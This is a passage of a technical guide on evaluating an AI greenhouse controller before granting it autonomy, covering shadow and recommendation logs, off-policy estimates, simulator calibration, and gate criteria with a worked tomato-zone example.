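Accepted proposals are not always carried out in full. Suppose that on a hot day the controller advises five extra shots of water, one every half hour from eleven in the morning. The grower is in a meeting and doesn't accept until noon, so only the last three shots go ahead. The log records an acceptance, but the plants got only 60 mL of the extra 100 mL, starting an hour late. If they wilt, the advice will look bad in the record.

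A similar problem arose at Great Lakes Greenhouses, where Koidra had designed its system assuming it would control the lighting, climate and irrigation. In the first trial, on organic eggplants in 2022, the growers kept control of the lamps. Tran reports that the system based its climate plans on its own lighting schedule, not the one the growers were using. A temperature that suits a brightly lit crop can be too warm for a dimly lit one, so a sensible climate plan and a sensible lighting schedule could still work poorly together. Koidra later changed the system to detect what the growers were doing and adjust to it.

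In recommendation mode, the log should therefore also record when the proposal arrived, when the grower answered, what the grower agreed to, and what the equipment actually did according to the climate computer. The controller should receive the record of what the equipment did before its next decision, so that it doesn't plan around water the plants never received. Each proposal also needs an expiry time, because advice to water at eleven may be wrong by four in the afternoon. When a proposal expires, the software should withdraw it and make a new one.

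To judge the advice by its results, analysts should group the cases by what the equipment did. Proposals that growers carried out in full and on time are the only direct evidence of how the crop responds to the controller's choices. They are also a biased sample, because growers are more likely to carry out advice they already agree with. The farm would often learn most about the controller from the proposals growers turned down.

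## Estimating what would have happened if the controller had acted

A shadow log records the results of the grower's actions, and the controller bases each proposal on conditions the grower created. The log can't show what would have happened if the controller had acted, which statisticians call a counterfactual. More logging wouldn't reveal it, so engineers have to estimate it.

### An error that builds up only in live operation

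Suppose a controller's choices make a greenhouse 0.2 °C too warm every hour, and that 90% of any deviation at the start of an hour is still there at the end. If the controller runs the greenhouse, the deviation e after t hours follows

$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + 0.2, \qquad e_t = 2\,(1-0.9^t)$$

The greenhouse is 0.2 °C too warm after one hour, 0.8 °C after five and 1.8 °C after a day. The deviation levels off at 2 °C, where the 10% lost each hour equals the 0.2 °C added. In shadow mode, the grower keeps the greenhouse on plan, so every hour starts from zero and the logged error never exceeds 0.2 °C. Under this controller, the example tomato zone would drift to the edge of its envelope and use up its limit of 10 degree-days within six days.

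A better controller might respond to the warmth, so that only 60% of each deviation remains after an hour. Its error would level off at 0.5 °C. The shadow log can't distinguish these two controllers, because the deviations they would have to correct never occur.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests of driving software

A test is open-loop if the software's outputs don't affect its later inputs, and closed-loop if they do. Shadow mode is open-loop. Self-driving car researchers have compared the two in detail, using recorded drives for open-loop tests and simulators for closed-loop tests.

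The early results were discouraging. In a 2023 contest, the software that ranked first in the open-loop test drove poorly in the closed-loop test. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that open-loop scores on the same benchmark favoured learned planners, while rule-based planners did well in closed-loop tests. Another team matched the best open-loop results on a popular dataset with a small neural network that received only the car's speed and acceleration, and nothing about the road.

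Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for newer systems. For seven of them, they compared the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path with the closed-loop driving score. The system whose planned path was closest to the human's had the second-lowest driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, though the figures in their table give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is clearly different from zero.

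A different open-loop score did much better. It penalises planned paths that would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90, and it put only 3 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. The system with the best marks for avoiding collisions fell from third place to fifth in closed loop, apparently because it drove too slowly. A farm could likewise score each proposal on its predicted consequences, such as whether the soil would become too dry, instead of on its distance from the grower's choice.

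These eight systems also differed in their sensors and training data, and the same software's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error reliably predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not between families. A shadow score may therefore be more useful for comparing two versions of one controller than controllers from two suppliers.

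Small errors probably explain part of the remaining gap. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score. If it keeps doing so over a whole route, it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. Wang and colleagues proposed this "snowball effect" but didn't test it directly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests often penalise valid alternatives and lack feedback from other road users. The review treats even the better open-loop scores as a proxy that can't replace a closed-loop test.

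Engineers can replay recorded weather accurately because the controller doesn't affect it. This gives farms an advantage over driving, where recorded traffic would have reacted to a different driver. However, the indoor air, soil, crop and staff would all have responded to the controller's actions.

### Reweighting the grower's records

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. Its basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to histories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. In the form given by Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, the estimate from n recorded crops is

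$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_1}{g_1}\times\frac{p_2}{g_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{p_H}{g_H}$$

Here R is a crop's result, such as its profit, and H is the number of decisions. For each decision, p is the probability that the controller would take the recorded action a in state s, and g is the probability that the grower would. If the grower gives 480 mL on a quarter of hot days and the controller would do so on half of them, the ratio p/g is two for each hot day with 480 mL. The estimate multiplies these ratios over the season.

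The method works only if the grower sometimes takes every action that the controller might take, a condition called overlap. Records from consistent growers are therefore the least useful for this purpose. If a grower always gives 400 mL on hot days, the records don't show what 480 mL would do on those days, and weighting can't make up for that.

Long seasons cause a further problem. Suppose both the grower and the controller always make one definite choice, and they agree on 90% of decisions, independently each time. The share of 20-decision sequences that match throughout is

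$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

The other 88% have a weight of zero. With 90 daily plans, only about one crop in 13,000 would match. With a decision every five minutes, fewer than 6% of days would match even at 99% agreement. Jiang and Xie show that the bound on the estimate's error grows exponentially with the number of decisions unless the two policies are almost the same.

In practice, agreement tends to come in runs rather than independently at each decision. More sequences therefore match than this calculation suggests, but they are mostly the easy ones. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found this in hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 3,855 patients, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that a learned policy would have chosen. The matching patients'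 stays averaged 3.7 decision intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

One of their estimates ranked never treating anyone as the best policy. The only patients whose records matched that policy had received neither of the two treatments, and they were less ill to begin with. A controller that never watered would have the same advantage, because the only matching records would come from overcast days when the grower didn't water either.

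A useful check is the effective sample size, which Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, calculate as

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one crop has a weight of 10 and nine others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 3.3, meaning the ten crops provide about as much information as 3.3 equally weighted ones. When Sun and Tang divided the same patients' records into steps of different lengths, the effective sample size reached only about 80 with hourly decisions but more than 350 with eight-hour ones. A farm should therefore use this method for daily plans, not five-minute settings. Even then, a grower with records of six crops can't have an effective sample size above six.

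The log also has to include every reason for the grower's choice that affects the result. Suppose the grower gives extra water whenever the leaves look limp. If nobody records the state of the leaves, extra water will look harmful in the data. A similar problem arises if we check whether the crop did best on days when the grower's dose was close to the controller's. Gottesman and colleagues plotted this comparison for their learned policy for treating patients, and patients did best when the doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones. The graph looked much the same when they replaced the policy's recommendations with random doses or no treatment, largely because sicker patients receive higher doses.

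Farms can get more from these methods by asking narrower questions, such as how one vent change affects the air temperature an hour later, which involves only one ratio. Growers can also create overlap by choosing at random between two doses they consider equally good and recording the odds. Jiang and Xie note that systems that make single decisions often include a little randomness for this reason. Choosing doses at random is a small live experiment, even though the grower has approved both.

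For longer sequences, *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) weights individual states and actions instead of whole histories. A record can then be useful even if the grower's earlier decisions differed from the controller's. This works only if the recorded state includes everything from the past that still matters. For example, tomato pollen depends on temperatures over the last several days, so recording only the current temperature isn't enough. Weighting also can't estimate what would happen in a dry pot if the grower never let one dry out.

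### Model-based and doubly robust estimates

A model-based estimate does not need matching sequences. Engineers use the log to fit a model that predicts the next state and the result of any action, then run the controller in it. The estimates vary less, but the model also makes predictions about actions the grower never tried, and these can be badly wrong. In the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used, 21% of patients died. Their model's estimate implied that the learned policy would save every patient and more than halve the average stay.

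A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction and corrects it where the records allow. For a single decision, *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula as

$$V_{DR} = \hat V(s) + \rho\,\big[r - \hat R(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the controller's policy. The bracket is the difference between the actual result r and the model's prediction for the action the grower took, and ρ is the importance sampling ratio.

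Suppose the grower gives 480 mL on one hot day in four and 400 mL on the rest, while the controller would always give 480 mL. The model predicts that plants given 480 mL will score 8 out of 10 for condition, but they score 7 on the day the grower gives it. The ratio that day is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, so the estimate is 8 + 4 × (7 − 8) = 4. On the other three days the ratio is zero, so the estimate stays at 8. The four-day average is 7, which matches the plants' actual score with 480 mL.

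*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) develops a version for long sequences that can be accurate as long as one of its two components is. But if the grower never gives 480 mL, the ratio is always zero, and the formula returns the model's 8 unchanged. Doubly robust estimates can also be too high when the model's predictions are too high. In the sepsis study, a doubly robust estimate made the learned policy appear better than the doctors, but this advantage disappeared with a method that didn't use the model.

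### Testing a simulator

A simulator or digital twin is also a model, usually based partly on physics. Engineers calibrate it by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces the measurements from one period, then test it on another. In both periods, they feed it the recorded weather and the grower's actions. The test period should come from different weeks, and preferably another season, because neighbouring hours are too similar to test the model well.

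During the test, the simulator also has to base each prediction on its own earlier ones. A digital twin normally corrects itself with each new measurement, which hides its errors just as the grower's actions hide the controller's.

In the worked example, the final error depends on how much of each deviation carries over from one hour to the next. If the true figure is 95% instead of 90%, the greenhouse drifts to 4 °C above plan instead of 2 °C. But after an hour, a deviation of 0.2 °C would differ by only 0.01 °C between the two figures, which no ordinary sensor could detect. The grower's larger changes are more informative. After six hours, a deviation of 3 °C would have shrunk to 1.6 °C at 90% and 2.2 °C at 95%.

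Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, tested four models this way on a miniature greenhouse about half a metre across. They trained the data-driven models twice, first on temperatures from 21.8 to 36.9 °C, then only on those up to 29.7 °C. On the same test records, which reached 33.3 °C, errors were larger after training on the narrower range. Error rose sharply even on one record that went only 0.3 °C above that range. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to long periods with the heater off, which were rare in the training data, though having less data overall may also have contributed. The simple physics model was about equally poor with both ranges.

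A controller that acts differently from the grower will take a greenhouse into conditions that the grower's records barely cover. Testing the simulator on held-out records from the same grower will therefore probably make it look more accurate than it would be with the controller in charge.

Rasheed and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning controller in the twin and ran it on the real box. It followed the target temperature fairly well, but unless its training penalised fan use, it kept the fan on for the whole test, so the heater had to run continuously too. Someone checking only the temperature would have missed this waste.

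### Auditing a simulator and its score

*Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (Bie, Xu and Wang, July 2026) describes a more detailed check. It divides the score used to train a controller into seven named parts, covering temperature, CO₂, humidity, light, screens and equipment use, and calculates each part both in simulation and from real greenhouse logs. If the controller earns its score in simulation by using the screens, an engineer can check whether the simulated greenhouse responds to screens as the real one does.

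The researchers first trained nine controllers in GreenLight-Gym, some with the parts added to the training score and some without. All nine beat the simulator's rule-based controller. Adding the parts made almost no difference to the ordinary score, which was 169.5 for tomatoes with them and 168.8 without.

They then calibrated the simulator on records from the cherry tomato experiment that Hemming and colleagues describe. They chose three-day windows from four greenhouses, used the first half of each to compare 24 sets of parameters, and kept the second half for testing. The test measure combined the errors in temperature (T), relative humidity (RH) and CO₂:

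$$J = \frac{\text{RMSE}(T)}{5} + \frac{\text{RMSE}(RH)}{20} + \frac{\text{RMSE}(CO_2)}{500}$$

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of the errors, with extra weight on large ones. The researchers rejected any parameter set that worsened the temperature error by more than 1 °C. The table compares the chosen set with the simulator's defaults.

| Greenhouse | Temperature error | Humidity error | CO₂ error |
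|---|---|---|---|
| AICU | 0.03 °C worse | 4.2 points better | 113 ppm better |
| Automatoes | 0.83 °C worse | 6.4 points better | 1,759 ppm better |
| Digilog | 0.65 °C better | 2.2 points better | 63 ppm better |
| Reference | 0.84 °C better | 4.3 points better | 91 ppm better |

The reported average improvements are 0.18 °C, 4.3 percentage points and 563 ppm. These are averages over seven rows of results, in which three greenhouses appear twice with identical figures. Counting each greenhouse once gives 0.16 °C, 4.3 percentage points and 506 ppm, and most of the CO₂ gain comes from one greenhouse. The abstract's claim that temperature didn't get worse in any case means only that no case exceeded the 1 °C allowance.

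The Automatoes greenhouse shows how a combined measure can hide a worse fit in the variable that matters. Calibration improved the CO₂ predictions there, which lowered J by 3.5, but worsened the temperature predictions, which raised J by less than 0.2. This greenhouse therefore had the largest improvement in J, even though the default simulator would have been better for testing a heating controller. The calibration should give most weight to the variables the controller will control.

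Three of the twelve adjusted parameters also ended at the limit of their permitted range. The researchers warn against treating the values as measurements of the real equipment. A wrong parameter can compensate for another error while the grower is in control, then cause errors when a controller uses the equipment differently.

The audit revealed two other problems. The simulator added up 96 scores a day, while the logs had one daily value, so the temperature scores seemed to differ by about five units. Once the scales matched, the gap was 0.1 or less. Calibration also changed the conclusions about the controllers. In the default simulator, adding the parts to the training score made the control of screens and lamps easier to describe with short if-then rules. After calibration, controllers trained either way were equally easy to describe.

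The total score did not reliably track yield. Among six teams growing cucumbers, its rank correlation with yield was 0.83, but a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The correlation was 0.20 for cherry tomatoes and 0.03 for dwarf tomatoes. A controller could therefore score very well in a well-calibrated simulator without growing more fruit. The researchers present the audit as a check to make before a greenhouse trial, and they didn't test any of the controllers on a crop.

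### Stress tests with changed parameters

Calibration never finds the exact parameters, so engineers should also test the controller with wrong ones. Van Laatum and colleagues did this by multiplying each of 28 crop parameters in GreenLight-Gym by a random factor:

$$\hat p = \mu_p(1+\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal U(-\delta,\delta)$$

They raised δ in steps from 0 to 30% and averaged 30 simulated runs of 60 days at each level. The two learned controllers stayed profitable throughout. Violations of the climate limits hardly changed, perhaps because the crop parameters have little effect on the air.

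This was a fairly easy test. The random factors changed at every time step during training, and if they also did in testing, most of the errors would cancel out over 60 days. A real crop that grows 20% more slowly than the model predicts will usually do so all season. The weather was also the same in training and testing, and the controllers had perfect measurements. Van Laatum and colleagues therefore call their results an upper limit.

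A harder test would keep each wrong value for the whole run and include the parameters that affect the air, such as heat loss and ventilation. It should also add sensor errors and delays, and report the worst runs as well as the average. In the worked example, a carry-over between 85% and 95% would give a final deviation between 1.3 and 4 °C. If the controller breaks a limit at a plausible parameter value, engineers can improve the controller, tighten its limits or measure the uncertain parameter more accurately.

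### What the estimates leave to a live trial

| Method | What it can support | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Claims about single decisions, or small changes that the grower already makes at times | Long sequences, and actions that the grower never takes |
| Doubly robust estimate | The same claims, usually with less variation | Returns the model's answer where there is no overlap |
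| Calibrated simulator | Predictions of air temperature or soil water over a few days, in conditions like those of the test period | Unfamiliar conditions, and most questions about yield and quality |
| Stress test | An estimate of how wrong the model can be before the controller breaks a limit | Faults that nobody thought to include |

Bad results from these methods are more informative than good ones. If a controller can't keep a simulated greenhouse within its limits, even with perfect sensors, there is little reason to let it run a real one. A controller that succeeds may do so only because of an error in the simulator.

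A live trial is the only way to find out how the crop responds to a climate the grower has never created. It also shows how the boiler, vents and valves respond to the controller's sequence of commands, and whether the fallback can recover the zone from a state the controller caused. Staff may also behave differently, perhaps by checking the plants less often once they know software is controlling the zone.

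Engineers should write down the simulator's predictions before the trial begins. If the simulator predicted a deviation of 0.5 °C on the first night and the zone drifts by 1.5 °C, they will know within a day that they need to recheck its forecasts for the rest of the crop.

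## Criteria for letting the controller act

The shadow log, the grower's answers and the simulator all leave some doubt about what the controller will do once its commands reach the valves, but someone still has to decide whether to let it act. An exit criterion is a condition, written in advance, that the controller must meet before it gains more authority. Engineers call the full set of criteria for one step a gate.

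The controller needs to meet eight criteria before it moves from recommendation mode to bounded autopilot. They cover the range of conditions tested, severe errors, the intervention rate, reviewed disagreements, performance compared with the grower's, fault drills, manual takeover and a named sign-off.

### Fixing the gate before the test

The farm should write down its thresholds before testing starts, because afterwards people can make almost any record look good. In the invented 60-day irrigation log, the controller proposed too little water on the six very hot days. Someone who wants the project to go ahead could call those days exceptional, leave them out and report excellent results without stating a false number.

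The farm also needs to make a separate decision for each action and each set of operating conditions. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes this for office AI assistants, which can earn autonomy in one skill while a person still checks another. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, approves each software release for particular vehicles, places and fleet sizes, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). A farm controller could meet the criteria for irrigating on cloudy days but not in a heatwave.

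Nobody publishes thresholds that a farm could copy. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people and AI systems share work, lists the evidence for promoting an AI system to greater autonomy, including override rates, incidents and stability across shifts, but leaves each field to set the numbers. Favarò and colleagues describe twelve criteria for releasing driving software but give no targets. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready.

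One useful check on a threshold is to score the grower's own records against it. If an experienced grower would fail, the threshold is probably wrong. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested an AI controller on the cooling plants of two large buildings. Some of the limits they had agreed with the operators were so tight that the existing controller broke them too.

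### Coverage and severe errors

Coverage is the amount of testing in each cell of the grid of growth stages and weather. A cell with too little testing stays in recommendation mode, however good the results are in other cells. Merging cells is the easiest way to inflate coverage. If "warm" covers everything from 22 to 36 °C, forty mild days can make the cell look well tested even if there were no hot days. The farm should therefore draw the grid before the test, and add to it when the controller moves to a new crop or building. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a similar step for cars, in which engineers set out how a new operating area differs from earlier ones and which test scenarios have changed.

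Favarò and colleagues also look at how often engineers are still discovering new kinds of dangerous situation. A farm can keep the same count. If the last month of testing revealed three faults nobody had thought of, more probably remain, even if every cell in the grid is full.

A severe error is a proposal that would have caused serious or lasting harm if the equipment had carried it out, such as leaving potted plants without water through a hot afternoon. The farm should list these errors in advance, define them with numbers, and count them separately from ordinary mistakes, because in an average a hundred slightly better days would outweigh one lost crop. Favarò and colleagues similarly split predicted collisions by severity and compare each level with a human benchmark.

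The threshold for severe errors should be zero, both in the controller's original proposals and in the actions that remain after the action filter corrects them. A severe error that gets through the filter means the limits are wrong, and one that the filter catches still counts against the controller because the filter may miss the next one.

People can get round this criterion by arguing about blame. When staff at Bleiswijk moved the pots and an algorithm stopped irrigating, its designers could reasonably have blamed the staff. The plants would have wilted whoever was at fault, so the count should depend on what would have happened to the crop.

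### What a clean record can prove

A record with no severe errors is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the controller fails in a share p of trials, independently each time. The chance of n clean trials in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If this chance is below 5%, a controller with that failure rate would rarely produce such a record, so we can rule the rate out with 95% confidence. The highest rate that we can't rule out is the one for which the chance is exactly 5%:

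$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 trials or more, 3/n is a good approximation. The table applies the formula to whole crops. It also shows how long each record would take in one compartment if each crop took 75 days, as the potted tomatoes at Bleiswijk did.

| Clean crops in a row | Failure rates excluded | Time in one compartment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% | 7 months |
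| 10 | Above 26% | 2 years |
| 30 | Above 10% | 6 years |
| 59 | Above 5% | 12 years |
| 299 | Above 1% | 61 years |

To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a farm needs 59 trials if none fail, or 93 if one does.

Vakhnovskyi requires at least three growth cycles before IOGRUCloud moves to full optimisation. Even if all three were perfect, they would exclude only failure rates above 63%. A controller that ruins half its crops would have a one-in-eight chance of completing three cycles without a failure, and one that ruins a tenth of its crops would have a 73% chance. In Vakhnovskyi's own example, a recommendation to cool the nights in the fifth week of flowering has a confidence score of only 76%, even though it draws on 23 similar cycles.

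Three cycles would still expose a controller that fails most of the time, and would test it at every growth stage. But he specifies no minimum record for the earlier step from recommendations to automatic changes within bounds, when the operator stops approving each action.

A supplier with many customers could offer much better evidence. IOGRUCloud runs more than 500 zones, which should produce hundreds of crops a year, enough to provide some evidence about failure rates near 1%. But Vakhnovskyi reports crop losses for only one site. Pooled figures would also need careful interpretation, because a faulty update could damage many zones at once, and a farm with a different crop or climate could have a different failure rate.

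### Why sixty days are not sixty trials

No farm can wait six years, but counting days or decisions instead of crops could be misleading. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 17,280 decisions in 60 days. If none of them went wrong, the formula would rule out failure rates above 0.02%.

That figure is invalid because the formula applies only to independent trials, and consecutive days are not independent. Tuesday's weather is usually much like Monday's, any water shortage in the plants carries over to the next day, and a probe that reads too wet on Monday will probably do so all week. A controller that copes with the first day of an overcast week will therefore usually cope with the other six.

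The weather spell, a run of days with similar conditions, is a more accurate unit to count than the day. If the 60 days contain 12 spells, and the controller either copes with a whole spell or doesn't, there are 12 trials. A record with no failures then rules out only failure rates above 22% of spells, compared with 5% of days if the days had been independent. Even 12 may be too many, because all the spells share the same probes, staff and software. For a question such as what happens when a probe drifts, the whole period may be a single trial.

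Weber and Taneja judge their assistant in blocks of work that don't overlap, which avoids one form of double counting. If the blocks overlapped, one good fortnight could appear in several results and look like a long run of success.

Given this arithmetic, most farms cannot properly prove that the controller is safe. So the case for letting it act has to rest partly on the action limits, which cap the damage from an error, and on drills that deliberately create rare faults.

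### Intervention rate and reviewed disagreements

The intervention rate is the share of proposed actions that the filter changes or blocks. A high rate means the filter is making many of the decisions, but a low rate may only mean that the limits are wide. Suppose the controller's daily irrigation volumes scatter around the grower's plan in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. A limit of 10% either side of the plan would change 32% of the proposals, a limit of 20% would change under 5%, and a limit of 30% would change 0.3%, although the controller is no better or worse in any of these cases.

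The farm therefore has to settle the limits before it sets a threshold for the intervention rate. A threshold of 5% of daily plans would allow about one intervention every three weeks, so someone could look into each one.

The intervention rate can also make the controller look worse than it is. When the controller in the example tomato zone raised the heating setpoint by 1 °C at two in the morning, the limit on the rate of change reduced nine proposals in a row before the setpoint reached its target. One harmless decision therefore counted as nine interventions. The log should count these reductions separately from proposals that break a limit on size, running total or combination.

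In recommendation mode, the grower's corrections provide a similar measure. Weber and Taneja promote a skill only if people correct less of its work than they did three blocks earlier, the correction rate is below a threshold, and a person authorises the change. A skill that never needed correction can't improve, so it could never be promoted under this rule. A farm can drop the improvement requirement and keep the rest. Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors to find out. A farm can do the same to measure automation bias. Their small pilot measured the quality of written drafts and didn't test the promotion rule.

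Disagreements between the controller and the grower need a reviewer's judgement. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes a simpler gate that counts every disagreement in shadow mode as a case the AI couldn't handle:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{all tasks} - \text{tasks with a disagreement}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the controller would score 0.93, and a script that never changed anything would score 0.95. A blind review is fairer because it allows for the grower being wrong. It measures the share of sampled disagreements in which other growers find the controller's choice acceptable. That choice doesn't have to be better than the grower's, since the aim at this stage is to do no worse.

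A threshold of 36 acceptable choices out of 40 is less strict than it sounds, because a controller that gets exactly 36 could still make unacceptable choices as much as 21% of the time. The supplier shouldn't choose the 40 cases, because it could pick trivial disagreements, which are easy to find and in which the controller's choice is nearly always acceptable.

### No worse than the grower

The farmer also needs to know that the controller's choices don't lead to worse results. A finding of "no significant difference" is poor evidence of this, because a trial as small as the Wageningen chrysanthemum trial can miss a large loss.

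A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the controller. The farm first states a margin Δ, the largest shortfall it would accept. The controller passes only if the pessimistic end of the estimate is still within the margin:

$$\bar d - t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} > -\Delta$$

Here d̄ is the average difference between the controller's results and the grower's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and n is the number of differences. The multiplier t gives 95% confidence and is about 1.8 when n is 10 to 15. A small or noisy trial now makes the controller harder to approve.

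The margin should be based on the farm's accounts. If the controller is expected to save €1.50 of energy per square metre, and the harvest from that area sells for €75, a 2% loss of harvest would cancel the saving. The margin therefore has to be smaller than 2%. Even a 2% margin would require a large trial. If harvests from identical compartments vary with a standard deviation of 5%, and the controller is truly as good as the grower, the farm would need nearly 80 compartments run by the controller and as many run by the grower for an 80% chance of passing.

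At this gate, the farm can measure a faster-responding outcome, such as the water left in the pots at sunset. On days when the grower finds both plans acceptable, the farm can toss a coin to decide which one to carry out. This comparison provides little evidence about days when the grower rejects the controller's plan, which is one reason to review disagreements separately.

Luo and colleagues ran the nearest documented equivalent. Their AI and the building's existing controller alternated days for three months at each of two sites. They discarded the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. They don't report setting a required margin in advance, but savings of that size would exceed most margins a farm might choose. They had also tuned the existing controller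 before the test, which made it harder to beat. The AI's advantage shrank in hot weather and under heavy demand, so an average over the three months would overstate its savings in a heatwave.

A farm can misread this kind of test in two main ways. First, anything that makes the two plans more alike makes the test easier to pass. If the grower edits every proposal back towards the usual schedule, the comparison will show no difference, even if the original proposals were bad. Second, small losses can add up unnoticed. If each software version is allowed to be 2% worse than the one before, five updates could lose almost 10%, so every version should be compared with the grower's results.

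### Fault drills, manual takeover and sign-off

Fault drills test what happens when a probe sticks, the forecast doesn't arrive, the filter crashes or a valve fails to close. For each fault, the farm writes down the safe response and the time allowed, and the controller, filter and fallback have to meet both in every drill. A lower threshold makes little sense because most of these faults will eventually happen.

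The drills should vary the time, weather and size of the fault, because the same software will usually respond to the same drill in the same way, and 59 repeats of one drill don't count as 59 trials. The supplier should see only part of the list beforehand. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, recommends starting on systems built for testing and adding real hardware later. A farm could start with a copy of the software, then connect it to the climate computer of an empty compartment.

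The manual takeover drill measures how long a person takes to gain control after an alarm. The threshold should be well below the time in which the crop could come to harm. If plants on a hot day can stand two hours without water, a 30-minute threshold leaves a margin in case something else goes wrong. Drills are most useful when they are unannounced and held at night or on a Sunday with whoever is on duty, because a drill at ten in the morning with the supplier's engineer in the room will make the farm look better prepared than it is.

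The person also has to know what to do next. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. At Vakhnovskyi's Illinois site, monitoring fell from 480 hours a month to 80, which saved a lot of time but gave the people who would have to take over far less practice.

Finally, a named person who doesn't work for the supplier and can refuse without being punished should sign for the decision. CISA's guidance makes people responsible for physical safety whatever tools they use, and calls for clear roles to avoid confusion about liability after an accident. The signed page should state the action, conditions, limits, software version and expiry date. A signature can easily become a formality, so the signatory should also write down which criterion came closest to failing and why that was acceptable.

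### A gate for the tomato zone

The example zone has had 60 days of shadow testing and 90 days of recommendations. The grower wants to know whether the controller may set the daily irrigation volume for fruiting plants, within 320 to 480 mL when the plan is 400 mL. Of the 150 days, 70 were dull, 68 were bright and 12 were very hot. All the thresholds and results in the table are invented, and a grower would have to justify each threshold for the crop.

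| Criterion | Threshold | Dull | Bright | Very hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | At least 14 separate spells | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Severe errors | None, before or after filtering | None | None | 4 before, none after |
| Intervention rate | At most 5% of daily plans | 2 of 70 | 3 of 68 | 12 of 12 |
| Reviewed disagreements | At least 90% acceptable | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 4 of 12 |
| Water in each pot at sunset | Less than 20 mL below the grower's result, with 95% confidence | At most 14 mL below | At most 21 mL below | No comparison |
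| Fault drills | All 20 handled safely | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Manual takeover | Three surprise drills, each within 30 minutes | 12, 19 and 26 minutes | The same drills | The same drills |
| Sign-off | Head grower, by name | Signed | Deferred | Refused |
| Result | | Pass | Extension | Fail |

The controller passes its shadow test on overcast days, so it may now set the irrigation on those days without asking, but only with this version of the software. If the sun comes out at noon, the zone goes back to recommendation mode, and the grower's schedule runs until someone responds to the controller's recommendation.

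Fifteen clean spells exclude only failure rates above 18%, so this pass is weaker evidence than the column of good results suggests. A controller that made a severe error in one dull spell out of ten would still have a 21% chance of a clean record here. This risk is acceptable only because of the limits, filter and fallback, so passing isn't a reason to loosen them.

There is not yet enough evidence to decide whether the controller can act on bright days. The pots held an average of 7 mL less under the controller's plans than under the grower's, which is within the 20 mL margin. But the standard deviation between spells was 25 mL, so with 11 spells the shortfall could be as large as 21 mL. Three more spells would meet the coverage criterion and, if the average and standard deviation stayed the same, lower that upper limit to 19 mL.

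*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI software before release, has a similar third outcome. It releases software that passes with enough test coverage and blocks software that fails. If the result is inconclusive or coverage is too low, a person reviews the case and may still approve the release. A farm should be stricter in those cases and keep the controller in recommendation mode, where waiting for three more bright spells does little harm.

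The farm should allow only one extension of the test, keep the same thresholds, and count the earlier results along with the new ones. Otherwise, people can keep extending the test until a bad controller passes by luck. If a bad controller has a 5% chance of passing any one test, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three separate tests.

The controller fails on very hot days. There were only three hot spells, but the four severe errors would still count if there had been more. The filter raised the dose on all 12 days because the zone's limits forbid any dose below plan when the air is unusually dry. The plants would have survived, but only because the filter was setting the irrigation dose.

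If engineers fix the fault, the new version of the software will have no test record. The farm can keep running the approved version on dull days while the new one goes through shadow testing from the start.

### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Google's data centre cooling is the best-known case of an AI moving from advice to direct control in industry. In 2016, Google began using an AI system that recommended cooling settings to its data centre operators. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that following this advice had saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. In August 2018, Google announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

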